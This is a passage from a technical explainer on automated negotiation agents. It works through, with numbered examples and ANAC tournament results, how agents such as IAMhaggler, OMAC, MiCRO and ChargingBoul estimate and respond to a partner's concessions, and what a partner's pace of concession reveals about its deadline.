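| What the partner revealed | Participants who accepted | Fairness rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
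| False preferences, identical to the participant's | 88% | 3.73 |
| Its true preferences | 58% | 2.81 |
| Nothing | 56% | 3.04 |

The honest partner did worse because it revealed how much it was keeping for itself. The groups were small and the participants judged an imagined deal with nothing at stake, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often such a lie would work in a real negotiation. But the comparison shows that the participants cared what the deal was worth to the partner as well as to themselves, and the lie worked by misleading them about how much the partner gained. An agent that relies on the proxy would treat all three partners alike, since its estimate depends only on the offers.

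Gratch and colleagues suggest testing a partner's claims by making a counteroffer that would be worth just as much to the partner if the claims were true. The customer can check the proxy in the same way. When the provider offers 140 dollars and nine days, the customer can reply with 155 dollars and three days. Both packages are worth 0.50 to the customer, so a provider with the same weights and opposite wishes would also value them equally. The actual provider values the counteroffer at 0.35 and its own offer at 0.80, so it will refuse. One refusal doesn't prove the proxy wrong, since a provider with the same weights might also refuse if it expected a better offer later. But the customer risks little by asking, because it gets 0.50 from either package. If the provider keeps refusing packages that should suit it equally well, the customer has good reason to stop trusting its estimates.

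## Forecasting the partner's future offers in one's own utility

An agent doesn't always need to know what its partner has given up. If the customer only wants to predict the provider's later offers so that it can decide whether to wait, it needs to know what those offers will be worth to itself. Its own utility measures this directly, rather than serving as a proxy. Even a free swap, which would be mistaken for a concession under the proxy, is correctly counted as an improvement in the offer.

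The provider's reasons still affect how long a trend can last. The provider that sold the same utility twice made each offer worth 0.15 more to the customer than the last, going from 0.05 to 0.50. A straight line through those offers reaches 0.95 three offers later, but the swaps that don't lower the provider's own utility run out at 0.80, and after that it can improve its offer only by conceding. A customer that extrapolates the line would therefore forecast too much, even though it measured every past offer correctly.

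Williams and colleagues built an agent around such forecasts and entered it in ANAC 2011 as IAMhaggler2011. The agent predicts how good the partner's offers will become, picks the best time to settle, and lowers its demands to match the partner's predicted offer by then.

### From thousands of offers to 36 points

The agent scores each incoming offer with its own utility function and notes the time. It keeps only the best offer from each 10-second window, so it collects at most 36 data points in a six-minute negotiation.

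Keeping the best offer removes much of the noise that a partner creates when it picks packages at random near its target. Take the provider that holds its target at 0.80 and whose offers are worth anything from 0.05 to 0.80 to the customer, all values being equally likely. The best of n such offers is worth 0.05 + 0.75·n/(n + 1) on average, and it varies less as n grows:

| Offers in the window | Average value of the best one | Standard deviation |
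|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.217 |
| 10 | 0.732 | 0.062 |
| 100 | 0.793 | 0.007 |

With 100 offers in each window, the best one is nearly always close to 0.80, the most the customer can get while the provider demands 0.80 for itself. Averaging the 100 offers would also reduce the noise to 0.022, but the average of 0.425 would badly understate what the customer could get. Williams and colleagues use the maximum because it is the best offer the agent has seen, so the agent can expect to reach agreement at that utility.

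The maximum depends on how fast the partner sends offers. If the provider speeds up from 10 offers per window to 100, the customer's utility from the best offer rises from about 0.73 to 0.79 without any concession. This rise would mislead an agent trying to measure concessions, but the forecast should include it because the customer can accept the better offer.

The windows also save time. The running time of the standard calculation for this kind of forecast grows with the cube of the number of points, and the agent uses up negotiation time while it computes.

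### Fitting the forecast

The agent extends the 36 points into the future with a Gaussian process, a method of fitting a curve without choosing its formula in advance. The method treats the values at all times, past and future, as random quantities with one joint normal distribution. The user supplies a mean function, which gives the expected value at each time before seeing any data, and a covariance function, which determines how closely the values at two times move together. Williams and colleagues use a straight line for the mean because they expect offers to improve. For the covariance they use the Matérn function, under which the correlation between the values at two times weakens as the times get further apart.

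Suppose the line predicts a best offer from the partner of 0.40 now, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the agent observes 0.50. Shortly afterwards, when the line is at 0.41 and the correlation with the present is 0.9, the forecast is 0.41 + 0.9·0.10 = 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10·√(1 − 0.9²) = 0.044. Much later, when the line is at 0.60 and the correlation is only 0.2, the forecast is 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.098. The forecast therefore follows the latest offers in the near future, then returns towards the line and becomes less certain further ahead.

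The choice of covariance function affects a Gaussian process's forecast. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) describes a later system that uses a Gaussian process to predict the partner's next proposal, and compares several covariance functions on 25 randomly generated negotiations.

### Choosing when to settle and what to ask for

The agent first looks for t\*, the time at which the partner's offers will be worth most to it after discounting. Suppose that 90 of 360 seconds have passed and that a deal loses value steadily, keeping 37% of it at the deadline. The customer's forecasts might be as follows:

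| Time | Forecast of the provider's best offer | Standard deviation | Forecast after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 180 seconds | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 270 seconds | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 360 seconds | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The best of these four times is 180 seconds. Without discounting, the customer would wait for the deadline. The real agent compares up to 101 points in time instead of four.

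It then chooses u\*, the utility it should ask for at t\*. Asking for more makes a deal better but less likely, so the agent maximises

u · (probability that the partner's best offer at t\* is worth at least u)

An agent concedes more when it is less sure of its forecast. At 180 seconds, with a forecast of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05, its best choice is 0.42, which it estimates has a 95% chance of success. If the standard deviation were 0.15, its best choice would be 0.39, with an estimated 77% chance.

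The published formula contains the opposite probability, that the partner's offer is worth at most u. Taken literally, it would make the agent ask for a utility of 1 every time. Williams's doctoral thesis, *Practical Strategies for Agent-Based Negotiation in Complex Environments* (2012), prints the same formula, but the explanation in both texts matches the version above.

The agent lowers its target in a straight line from its present value to u\* at t\*. It does not drop to u\* at once or wait until t\* to concede, because the forecast may be wrong. It recalculates u\* and t\* at the end of each window. If the customer's target is now 0.90, it will fall by about 0.053 per window. If the provider's offers rise steadily from 0.30 to 0.50 as forecast, they will meet the falling target after about 169 seconds, and the customer will accept a deal worth 0.48.

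A risk parameter r can make the agent more demanding. The agent replaces each utility u with uʳ in its calculations. With r = 4, a mediocre deal counts for very little, so given the same forecasts, the customer would wait until the deadline and ask for 0.67, despite having only a 44% chance of getting it.

### Where the proxy comes back

The customer can choose t\* by predicting only the provider's offers, but to choose u\* it must also predict what the provider will accept. Williams and colleagues assume that the provider will accept any package that gives the customer no more utility than the provider's own offers would by then. This assumption relies on the own-utility proxy again, because it treats packages that are equally good for the customer as equally good for the provider.

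Suppose the customer again gives price a weight of 0.8 and delivery 0.2, while the provider's weights are the reverse. The customer correctly forecasts that the provider will offer 140 dollars and nine days, which is worth 0.50 to the customer and 0.80 to the provider. Two offers the customer could make at that point show how the assumption fails:

| Customer's offer | Utility to the customer | Agent's prediction | Utility to the provider |
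|---|---|---|---|
| 170 dollars, immediate | 0.44 | The provider accepts | 0.14 |
| 110 dollars, 10 days | 0.72 | The provider refuses | 0.82 |

A provider that demands 0.80 would do the opposite in both cases. The customer would concede more than it needs to because it overlooks the trade between price and delivery.

As its one safeguard, when its target falls below the partner's best offer so far, the agent sends that package back instead of a random one of similar value. A partner that only lowers its demands over time should accept a package it once proposed.

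Sending many offers also helps, since some of the random packages will happen to suit the partner. Williams measured the distance, in utility, between agreements and the nearest Pareto-optimal outcomes. The 2012 version of the agent, which sent 14 to 49 offers a second, averaged 0.017, and the averages for all eight agents he compared were between 0.015 and 0.022. An agent limited to 20 offers would have far fewer chances to find a good package by luck.

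### How the agent did in its first tests

Williams and colleagues ran their agent against the six highest-placed entrants from ANAC 2010, two of which were their own earlier agents. They used the three negotiations from that competition, each with and without discounting, and repeated the tournament 20 times. Both sides knew they shared a 360-second deadline, so the agent never had to infer its partner's.

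The normalised score below rescales utilities using the highest and lowest that any agent achieved. In self-play, an agent negotiates against a copy of itself.

| Version | Normalised score | Runner-up's normalised score | Average utility | Self-play, share of the possible maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral (r = 1) | 0.846 | 0.688 | 0.492 | 91.9% |
| Risk-seeking (r = 4) | 0.887 | 0.665 | 0.459 | 76.9% |

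The agent owed its lead to the largest negotiation, a travel plan with 188,160 possible agreements, where no rival got more than 62% of the agent's score. In the smaller negotiations, it trailed some rivals by up to 16%. Half of the settings had discounting, which the 2010 competition lacked, so some rivals may have been poorly prepared for it.

The risk-seeking version won by a larger margin although it scored lower, because its slow concessions also reduced the other agents' scores. Williams later called this behaviour spitefulness. When he tested a new form of it in eight-player tournaments, the agent's own score fell faster than its rivals', and he switched it off for the rest of his experiments.

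### An earlier agent and a later rival

The team's first forecaster, IAMhaggler2010, also worked in its own utility, but it fitted a fixed formula. Williams, Robu and colleagues, in *IAMhaggler*, describe how it recorded the best offer received so far and fitted the curve

U(t) = U₀ + eᵃ·tᵇ

where U₀ is the value of the partner's first offer and the agent estimates a and b from the data. It found the best time on this curve after discounting, then chose a concession exponent that would bring its own demands to the predicted utility at that time. It learned a model of the partner's preferences in some negotiations, but used it only to choose packages.

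The curve gave no measure of uncertainty, so the agent conceded in the same way whether or not the forecast was reliable. To limit the harm from poor forecasts, its designers kept the exponent between 0.01 and 2 and ignored the forecast for the first tenth of the negotiation. For every offer observed, they also added an artificial point at the deadline with a value of 0.95. Williams explains that this made the curve less likely to rise above 1, but it must also have made the forecasts too optimistic about stubborn partners.

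*An Efficient and Adaptive Approach to Negotiation in Complex Environments* (Chen and Weiss, 2012) proposes OMAC, a strategy that starts from the same data as IAMhaggler2011. OMAC divides a 180-second negotiation into 100 intervals and keeps the partner's best offer from each, measured by OMAC's own utility. It then uses wavelets to separate the slow trend in this series from the fast changes. It discards the fast changes and extends the trend with a smooth curve, by at most 15 intervals, or 27 seconds.

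OMAC also has a minimum demand that falls over time whatever the partner does. If the forecast rises above this minimum, OMAC aims for the time when the forecast exceeds it by the most. If the forecast stays below the minimum but comes within 5% of it, OMAC settles for the forecast. Otherwise it ignores the forecast and follows the minimum. Chen and Weiss added this rule because a low forecast of a tough partner's offers would otherwise make the agent give in.

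In tests against the top five agents of ANAC 2011 in ten settings, OMAC had the highest normalised score, 0.772. The 2011 winner scored 0.682, and IAMhaggler2011 came last with 0.538. OMAC differs from IAMhaggler2011 in both its forecasting method and its minimum demand, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the difference in their scores.

### Partners that hold out

The forecasters did fairly well in competitions, though none of these four entries won. Scores are comparable only within the same year.

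| Year | Agent | Place in the final | Score | Winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | IAMhaggler2010 | 4th of 7 | 0.573 | 0.766 |
| 2011 | IAMhaggler2011 | 3rd of 8 | 0.686 | 0.749 |
| 2012 | OMACagent | Shared 3rd of 8 | 0.618 | 0.626 |
| 2012 | IAMhaggler2012 | 7th of 8 | 0.535 | 0.626 |

The 2010 place comes from Williams's thesis, but the team wrote in an earlier description of the agent that it finished third. The 2011 scores come from Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, who repeated that year's final 30 times for *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (2013). OMACagent was a light version of OMAC, according to Maastricht University's *Shared Third Place at ANAC 2012* (2012).

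Baarslag and colleagues also measured how far each 2011 finalist would concede, on a scale from 0 (the agent asks only for its own best outcome) to 1 (the agent yields completely). Against a partner that conceded steadily, IAMhaggler2011 scored 0.419 and HardHeaded, the winner, scored 0.041. Against a partner that never conceded, IAMhaggler2011 scored 0.987 and HardHeaded scored 0.622. HardHeaded's demands follow a curve that its designers fixed in advance.

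IAMhaggler2011 concedes so much because it treats the partner's future offers as given. Suppose the provider repeats an offer worth 0.30 to the customer. The forecast settles at about 0.30, the customer's target falls to meet it, and the customer accepts. The calculation ignores the possibility that the provider might have offered more if the customer had held out. This fault differs from a tit-for-tat agent's over-concession because it would remain even if the customer could measure every concession perfectly.

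Other agents benefited from this. Averaged over the eight negotiations in the 2011 final, every finalist got its best result against IAMhaggler2011, including IAMhaggler2011 itself. HardHeaded averaged 0.913 against it, while IAMhaggler2011 averaged 0.611. Gahboninho, the runner-up, did almost as well as HardHeaded because it is designed to check early on whether its partner is adapting to it and, if so, to concede almost nothing.

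Conceding early does less harm when deals lose value quickly. IAMhaggler2011 had the best score in the two 2011 negotiations with the heaviest discounting. Williams found the same pattern when he reran the 2012 finalists, with an improved version of his own agent, in 216 settings. The improved agent came first where a deal lost half its value by the deadline, scoring 0.538 against 0.526 for the next agent. Without discounting it scored 0.655, well behind the leader's 0.726. Overall it came fifth with 0.587, much closer to OMACagent's 0.605 than in the competition.

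An agent can also do well in these tournaments without forecasting. MiCRO, a strategy that neither learns nor models its partner, came second of 15 in ANAC 2023 and beat top agents from several earlier years in its developers' experiments. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) reports that the developers concluded the competition's usual negotiations may be too simple to show what more sophisticated agents can do.

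## Other ways to measure a concession: learning the partner's preferences or counting its new offers

The own-utility proxy goes wrong because it measures the partner's moves by the agent's own priorities. The agent can instead try to learn the partner's priorities by building a preference model, an estimate of the partner's utility function based on its offers. Or it can stop measuring the size of each concession and count how many different offers the partner has made.

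### Learning priorities with Bayes' rule

Hindriks and Tykhonov, in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (2008), start from a list of hypotheses about the partner's utility function, which they take to be linear additive. Each hypothesis has two parts:

- **Weights.** A hypothesis ranks the n issues from least important (k = 1) to most important (k = n) and gives each the weight 2k/(n(n + 1)). With two issues the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. With four they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.
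- **Scoring functions.** For each issue, the partner's score rises in a straight line, falls in a straight line, or peaks somewhere in between and falls off on both sides. A mixture of these shapes can approximate others.

To test a hypothesis against an offer, the agent needs some idea of what the offer is worth to the partner. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the partner opens with its best package and then lowers its demands over time. In their experiments the assumed utility of the offer in round t is 1 − 0.05t. A hypothesis h that gives the offer the utility uₕ then has a likelihood proportional to

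exp(−(1 − 0.05t − uₕ)² / 2σ²)

where σ expresses how unsure the agent is about the partner's pace. The agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the customer knows that the provider wants a high price and late delivery, both scored in straight lines, but not which matters more. It gives each ranking a probability of 50% and sets σ to 0.1. The provider opens in round 0 with 200 dollars and ten days. Both hypotheses score that package at 1, so it contains no information about the weights. The provider then cuts the price by 25 dollars a round:

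| Round | Provider's offer | Assumed utility | Utility if price matters more | Utility if delivery matters more | Probability that delivery matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 dollars, 10 days | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 65% |
| 2 | 150 dollars, 10 days | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 96% |
| 3 | 125 dollars, 10 days | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 99.98% |

If the provider cared more about price than delivery, the third cut would have left it with only half its utility, far below the assumed 0.85. The customer therefore concludes that the provider cares more about delivery.

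### Assuming the pace in order to learn it

The customer infers the provider's priorities by assuming how fast the provider concedes. Using those priorities to measure how fast the provider concedes would therefore be circular.

The result depends heavily on the concession the customer assumes. Given the same three offers, a customer that assumes the provider gives up 0.20 a round instead of 0.05 ends up 99.98% sure that price matters more. Each cut of 25 dollars lowers the provider's utility by 0.25w, where w is its weight on price. A steady concession of c per round therefore implies that w = 4c, and any c between 0 and 0.25 has a matching weight. A provider with a price weight of 0.2 that concedes 0.05 a round would send the same offers as one with a price weight of 0.8 that concedes 0.20. If the customer is free to choose any weight and assumes a concession of 0.05, it will infer a weight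 of 0.2 and use that weight to calculate a concession of 0.05, the same number it assumed.

Hindriks and Tykhonov reply that some assumption is necessary and that theirs is loose, since σ allows for partners that deviate from the assumed pace. They also warn that an agent too certain of the pace may learn the wrong preferences. With σ = 0.3, the customer would be only 73% sure after the third cut that delivery matters more. The larger σ makes the customer less certain, but the assumed pace still determines which ranking the customer favours.

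A better remedy is to treat the pace as unknown too. Suppose the customer considers each pace, 0.05 and 0.20, with each ranking. After three price cuts, it assigns a probability of almost 50% each to "slow, and delivery matters more" and "fast, and price matters more", which is correct given what it has seen. An agent can add hypotheses about the partner's deadline in the same way.

A different kind of offer can then show which explanation is right. Suppose the provider offers 180 dollars and eight days in round 4. Both issues have moved by a fifth of their range from the opening offer, so the offer is worth 0.80 to the provider whatever weights the provider gives them. The slow pace predicts a value of 0.80 for round 4 and the fast pace predicts 0.20, so the customer can be almost certain that the provider is slow and cares more about delivery.

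Even without a formula for the pace, the customer can learn from that offer by assuming only that the provider never raises its demands. Compared with its best package, the provider gave up 0.75w in round 3 and 0.20 in round 4. So 0.75w can be at most 0.20, and w at most 0.27. This works only if the provider opened with its best package and the scoring functions are straight lines. It also fails against a partner like Random Walker, whose demands go up as often as down.

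### When the assumed pace is wrong

Many agents concede far more slowly at first than the formula predicts. The Boulware provider with e = 0.2 and a deadline of 20 rounds still demands 0.98 in round 10, while the formula gives 0.50.

Suppose a slow provider with weights of 0.2 on price and 0.8 on delivery asks for 200 dollars and ten days through round 9, then for 190 dollars and ten days in rounds 10, 11 and 12. It has given up 0.02 in utility, while the formula implies a loss of half its utility or more. Neither ranking of the two issues fits, but the wrong one, which puts price first, fits slightly better because it implies that the provider lost more utility by cutting its price. After round 10, the customer is 82% sure that the provider cares more about price. After round 12, it is 99% sure, because it treats each repeated offer as new evidence.

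A customer that itself cares mostly about price would now believe that the two sides have the same priorities. It would see no reason to propose 100 dollars and ten days, the package that gives each side a utility of 0.80.

The formula also reaches zero in round 20 and is negative after that. Hindriks and Tykhonov were considering negotiations of about 5 to 30 moves. In a tournament where agents exchange thousands of offers, an agent has to base the assumed pace of concession on the share of time elapsed rather than the round number.

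### What the model gained in tests

Hindriks and Tykhonov tested agents that used the model to choose packages. At each turn, the agent considered packages worth as much to it as its last offer and looked for the one the model rated best for the partner. When it could find no improvement, it lowered its target by a fixed step. They compared these agents with ABMP, which concedes on every issue without a model, and with Trade-Off, which starts with information about which values resemble each other but treats all issues as equally important to the partner. All the agents played against a partner that used Trade-Off.

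One test was a service contract with four issues and 810,000 possible agreements, in which the sides wanted opposite things on every issue:

| Dealer's strategy | Utility to the buyer | Utility to the dealer |
|---|---|---|
| ABMP | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Trade-Off | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Bayesian model | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The Bayesian agent got the same result whether or not it knew about the issues in advance. In a five-issue negotiation between an employer and an employee, only the Bayesian agents reached an agreement close to Pareto optimal.

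The number of hypotheses grows very quickly with the number of issues. With ten issues and five possible scoring functions for each, there are about 35 trillion combinations. For larger negotiations, Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore update each issue's weight and scoring function separately, using the current best estimates for everything else. This leaves 100 hypotheses if each weight has five possible values. In a ten-issue negotiation between a police union and a city, with over seven million possible agreements, this version did about as well as Trade-Off during the bidding and reached a better final agreement. But without advance knowledge, it made some large unfortunate moves, which left both sides worse off.

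These gains are weak evidence of how well the model measures concessions. The agents conceded by fixed steps, so they never needed to know how much their partner had given up. They also needed to find good trades, but for that an agent can usually rely on knowing which issues matter more to its partner. Measuring a concession requires the actual weights. In the first example, the customer correctly learned that delivery matters more to the provider, but it estimated the provider's price weight as 1/3 when the true weight is 0.2. It would therefore measure each price cut as a concession of 0.083 when the provider gave up 0.05. That is still much closer than the 0.20 that a customer with a price weight of 0.8 would get from the proxy.

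Hindriks and Tykhonov left the comparison of learned and true preferences to later work. In their survey, Baarslag and colleagues give guidelines for choosing a performance measure that suits each type of model.

### Reciprocating with a learned model

The free swap and the hidden concession that misled the proxy make a good test of what a model adds to tit-for-tat. The customer's weights are 0.8 on price and 0.2 on delivery, and the provider's are the reverse. If the customer applies the Bayesian method to the swap, with the assumed pace of 0.05 a round and σ = 0.1, it becomes 97% sure that delivery matters more to the provider. Taking that ranking as settled, it measures the two moves as follows:

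| Provider's move | True concession | Own-utility proxy | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 190 dollars, 8 days to 150 dollars, 9 days | 0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| From 150 dollars, 9 days to 162.50 dollars, 4 days | 0.375 | 0 | 0.29 |

After the swap, the customer lowers its target from 0.92 to about 0.85. With the proxy, it would have lowered it to 0.62. It then looks for a package at that level that suits the provider and proposes 100 dollars and delivery in seven days, worth 0.86 to itself and 0.56 to the provider. The provider accepts because the offer it was about to make, 162.50 dollars and four days, is worth less to it, at 0.445.

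With the proxy alone, the negotiation stalled. If the customer had used the proxy to set its target and the model only to choose a package, as Nice Tit for Tat does, it would have proposed $122.50 and ten days. The provider would have accepted that too, but the customer's utility would have been 0.62 instead of 0.86. Choosing a suitable package secured the deal in both cases, and measuring the concession better accounts for the 0.24 difference in utility.

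### Counting what the partner leaves unchanged

Frequency models replace the assumption about pace with the assumption that a partner first changes the issues it cares least about and keeps asking for the values it likes best. In a simple version, the agent starts by giving every issue equal weight, then adds a fixed amount to the weight of each issue that the partner left unchanged from its previous offer. The agent scores each value by how often the partner has proposed it, relative to the most frequent value for that issue.

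In the Bayesian example, the provider made five offers: 200, 175, 150 and 125 dollars with ten days, then 180 dollars with eight days. From one offer to the next, the price changed every time, but the delivery time stayed the same three times. The customer starts both weights at 0.5 and adds 0.1 to an issue's weight each time that issue stays the same. This gives 0.5 for price and 0.8 for delivery, or 0.38 and 0.62 when rescaled to sum to 1. The method correctly ranks delivery above price, and the customer did not have to guess how fast the provider was conceding.

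The scores for individual values are much less accurate. Each price has appeared once, so 125 dollars gets the same score as 200, and the model detects no concession in the first four offers. Eight days has appeared once and ten days four times, so eight days scores 0.25, although the provider's true score for it is 0.80. Such counts are useful only when there are many offers and each issue has few possible values.

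The estimated weights can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the partner's priorities. Suppose the provider puts a weight of 0.8 on price, holds its target at 0.80, and picks at random among packages of that value, rounded to whole dollars and whole days. Its prices will range from 175 to 200 dollars and its delivery times from 0 to 10 days. Because there are more prices to choose from, two successive offers will have the same price about 4% of the time and the same delivery time about 10% of the time, so the model will assign delivery a larger weight than price.

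Repeated offers also shrink the differences between the weights, because they leave every issue unchanged and so add equally to all of them. Ten repeats of the last offer in the example would move the weights from 0.38 and 0.62 to 0.45 and 0.55. Anna's trick with the bananas would also work on the model, because an issue gains weight when the partner refuses to move on it, whether or not the partner cares about it.

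### MiCRO: one new offer for another

De Jonge introduced MiCRO, short for Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers, in 2022. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* sets out the original algorithm:

1. Before the negotiation, the agent sorts all possible offers from best to worst for itself.
2. If it has made no more different offers than it has received, it proposes the next offer on its list.
3. If it has made more, it repeats one of its earlier offers, chosen at random. It does the same if the next offer on the list is below its reservation value.
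4. It accepts an incoming offer that is at least as good as the worst one it is currently willing to make, provided that the offer also meets its reservation value.

For a short trace, let the price be 100, 150 or 200 dollars and the delivery time 0, 5 or 10 days. The customer again weights price at 0.8, the provider weights delivery at 0.8, and the customer uses MiCRO:

| Round | Provider's offer | Different offers received | Different offers already made | Customer's reply |
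|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 dollars, 10 days | 1 | 0 | New: 100 dollars, immediate |
| 2 | 200 dollars, 10 days | 1 | 1 | New: 100 dollars, 5 days |
| 3 | 200 dollars, 10 days | 1 | 2 | Repeats one of its two offers |
| 4 | 150 dollars, 10 days | 2 | 2 | New: 100 dollars, 10 days |

The last package is worth 0.80 to each side. It is also the next one on the provider's list, so a provider that accepts anything as good as its next offer will take it. The customer found this package by working down its own list, without knowing anything about the provider's priorities. When the provider stopped making new offers, the customer made one more new offer and then waited.

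MiCRO needs only the order of its own preferences, so the arbitrary scale of utility doesn't affect it. It is also hard for a partner to exploit by improving a bad offer without giving up any utility of its own. The provider that sold the same utility twice used four offers to bring a tit-for-tat customer down from a utility of 0.95 to 0.50. If prices come in whole dollars and delivery times in half days, there are 2,121 possible packages. A MiCRO customer would answer the same four offers with its four best packages, the last of which is still worth 0.98 to it.

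De Jonge intended MiCRO as a benchmark for judging other strategies and the negotiations used to test them, not for practical use. He proved that, under conditions that usually hold in ANAC, it is optimal among the strategies he calls consistent. It came ninth of 19 in ANAC 2022 and second the following year, but a later analysis found that it formed the best empirical Nash equilibrium of all the 2022 entrants. An empirical Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no player would gain by switching alone, judging by the measured scores.

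### What counting misses

Counting treats every new offer as one step, however much or little it costs the partner. Suppose there are only five possible packages:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to the customer | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Utility to the provider | 0 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

If both sides use MiCRO and the provider opens, they meet at package C. Each has moved two places down its list, but the customer has given up 0.60 in utility and the provider 0.10. A partner with many packages of nearly equal value can therefore keep making new offers while giving up little utility, whereas an agent with few good packages loses a lot with each reply.

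MiCRO also needs many rounds when there are many packages. With the 2,121 packages above, the customer's twentieth offer would still be worth 0.95 to it. If the provider had to leave after round 20, the two sides would probably not agree unless the provider made most of the concessions. The customer also cannot tell from the count that the provider is running out of time. A provider that drops its demand from 0.90 to 0.50 in one new offer gets the same small concession in return as one that drops it to 0.89.

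### MiCRO with more than two agents

With several partners, MiCRO needs a rule for combining their counts of new offers. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* considers the highest count, the average and the lowest, and chooses the lowest. If two agents followed the highest count, they would keep conceding in response to each other's new offers even while a third agent conceded nothing.

Following the lowest count can lead to deadlock in three-party negotiations, which continue until everyone has accepted the same offer. Suppose agent 2 has made fewer new offers than agents 1 and 3, so they are repeating old ones. Agent 2 is ready to make a new offer, but it prefers the one agent 1 has just repeated and accepts that instead. Agent 3 rejects it. No one has made a new offer, so the same thing can happen again in the next round. Counting an agent's acceptance of a new package as a new offer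 solves this problem, since accepting a package commits the agent to the same terms as proposing it.

The new version played against three winners of multilateral ANAC competitions in ten negotiations from 2015. Every combination of three agents met in every assignment of roles:

| Agent | Average utility | Standard error | Share of negotiations ending in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 0.0035 | 92.6% |
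| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.805 | 0.0032 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko | 0.796 | 0.0040 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 | 0.758 | 0.0031 | 99.0% |

The lead over AgreeableAgent2018 is small enough that it may be due to chance. Three MiCRO agents negotiating with each other averaged 0.837, and none of them would have gained by switching to another of the four strategies. Three PonPoko agents were also in equilibrium, but averaged only 0.746. MiCRO did worst against one copy of itself and one PonPoko, scoring 0.631, while each of the other three strategies would have scored at least 0.688 in its place.

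### Combining counts with a preference model

ChargingBoul, which came second in ANAC 2022, uses a frequency model and two simple measures of how its partner concedes (Shymanski, 2025, *ChargingBoul*). *Analysis of Learning Agents in Automated Negotiation* explains that the rules that year let agents learn from earlier sessions and adapt to specific opponents, which suited ChargingBoul.

After each negotiation, ChargingBoul splits the partner's sequence of offers in half and counts the distinct offers in each half. If the second half contains more, it adds one to an index and repeats the process on that half alone. Suppose a partner sends 64 offers. The first 62 are identical, and the last two are new and different from each other. The second half contains more distinct offers at each of the first five splits, so the index is 5, and both new offers fall in the last 1/32 of the negotiation.

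A second index works the same way but compares the average utility of the offers in each half. ChargingBoul treats a rise in this average as a sign that the partner is conceding. That makes sense only if it measures the offers in its own utility, so the proxy is back in use here, although averaging over many offers removes some of the noise. The two indices determine how ChargingBoul behaves the next time it meets the same partner:

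| New-offer index | Average-utility index | Class of partner | ChargingBoul's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | Any | Boulware | Concedes as late as the partner did |
| Below 5 | 2 or less | Hardliner | Keeps its default strategy |
| Below 5 | Above 2 | Conceder | Lowers its minimum demand from 0.5 to 0.4 |

ChargingBoul's own demands follow the polynomial time-dependent curve, with a default exponent of 0.1. Against a Boulware partner, it sets the exponent to 0.2·2^(5 − index), which is 0.2 for an index of 5 and 0.1 for an index of 6. It also expects the partner to be near its limit in the last 1/32 of the time if the index is 5, and in the last 1/64 if it is 6. On a curve with an exponent of 0.2, an agent has indeed made 85% of its total concession when 1/32 of the time remains. ChargingBoul thus uses the count to estimate the shape of the partner's concession curve. Both sides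 know the deadline, so it doesn't need to estimate that.

ChargingBoul uses the frequency model in that final period. Against a Boulware partner, it lowers its minimum demand to 0.3. If the best offer it has received is worth more than 0.3 to itself and, by the model's estimate, less than 0.6 to the partner, it proposes the same package back. Otherwise it continues with its normal offers. This rule allows a poor deal at the last moment, but not one that seems to give a stubborn partner far more than ChargingBoul gets.

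ChargingBoul averaged 0.724 in the competition, 0.001 behind the winner. After the developers of another entrant fixed a bug, the organisers reran the tournament unofficially, and ChargingBoul came first with 0.742. It also came first when all the agents ran without their learning mechanisms, so its success can't have depended mainly on what it learned about its partners in earlier negotiations. The developers of an agent called ANOTO later tested ChargingBoul against a different set of agents, and it came tenth with 0.62.

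## What the pace of concessions can reveal about a deadline

ChargingBoul could compare its partner's concessions with a deadline that both sides knew. Suppose instead that the provider's deadline is private, and the customer tries to infer it from how fast the provider concedes. Suppose also that the customer has two advantages it would normally lack. It knows that the provider uses the polynomial time-dependent tactic, and it can measure each concession exactly in the provider's own utility. Simple algebra shows that the offers still don't determine the deadline.

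### One curve, many deadlines

Under this tactic, the utility that the provider has conceded by time t is

C(t) = (1 − r)·(t/T)^(1/e) = A·t^(1/e), where A = (1 − r)/T^(1/e)

The opening offer and two later ones are enough to find e and A. If the provider has conceded 0.006 by round 10 and 0.024 by round 20, then doubling the time has quadrupled the concession. So 1/e = 2, which makes e = 0.5, and A = 0.006/10² = 0.00006. In general, for two times t₁ and t₂,

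e = ln(t₂/t₁) / ln(C(t₂)/C(t₁))

All later offers lie on the same curve, so they add nothing. The reservation value r and the deadline T affect the offers only through A, and many pairs of values give the same A. Here are three of them for e = 0.5 and A = 0.00006:

| Reservation value | Deadline | Demand in round 30 | Round 70 | Round 100 | Round 122 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70.7 | 0.946 | 0.706 | Gone | Gone |
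| 0.4 | 100 | 0.946 | 0.706 | 0.400 | Gone |
| 0.1 | 122.5 | 0.946 | 0.706 | 0.400 | 0.107 |

Until round 70, the customer can't tell these three providers apart. If it keeps stalling after that, it loses the deal with the first provider but gets much better offers from the third.

The customer can still set limits on the deadline. It can't have passed already, and since r can't be below 0, T can't exceed (1/A)^e, which is 129 here. In round 70 the customer therefore knows the deadline lies between rounds 70 and 129. The provider's presence in round 71 would rule out the first row, but its offers would not.

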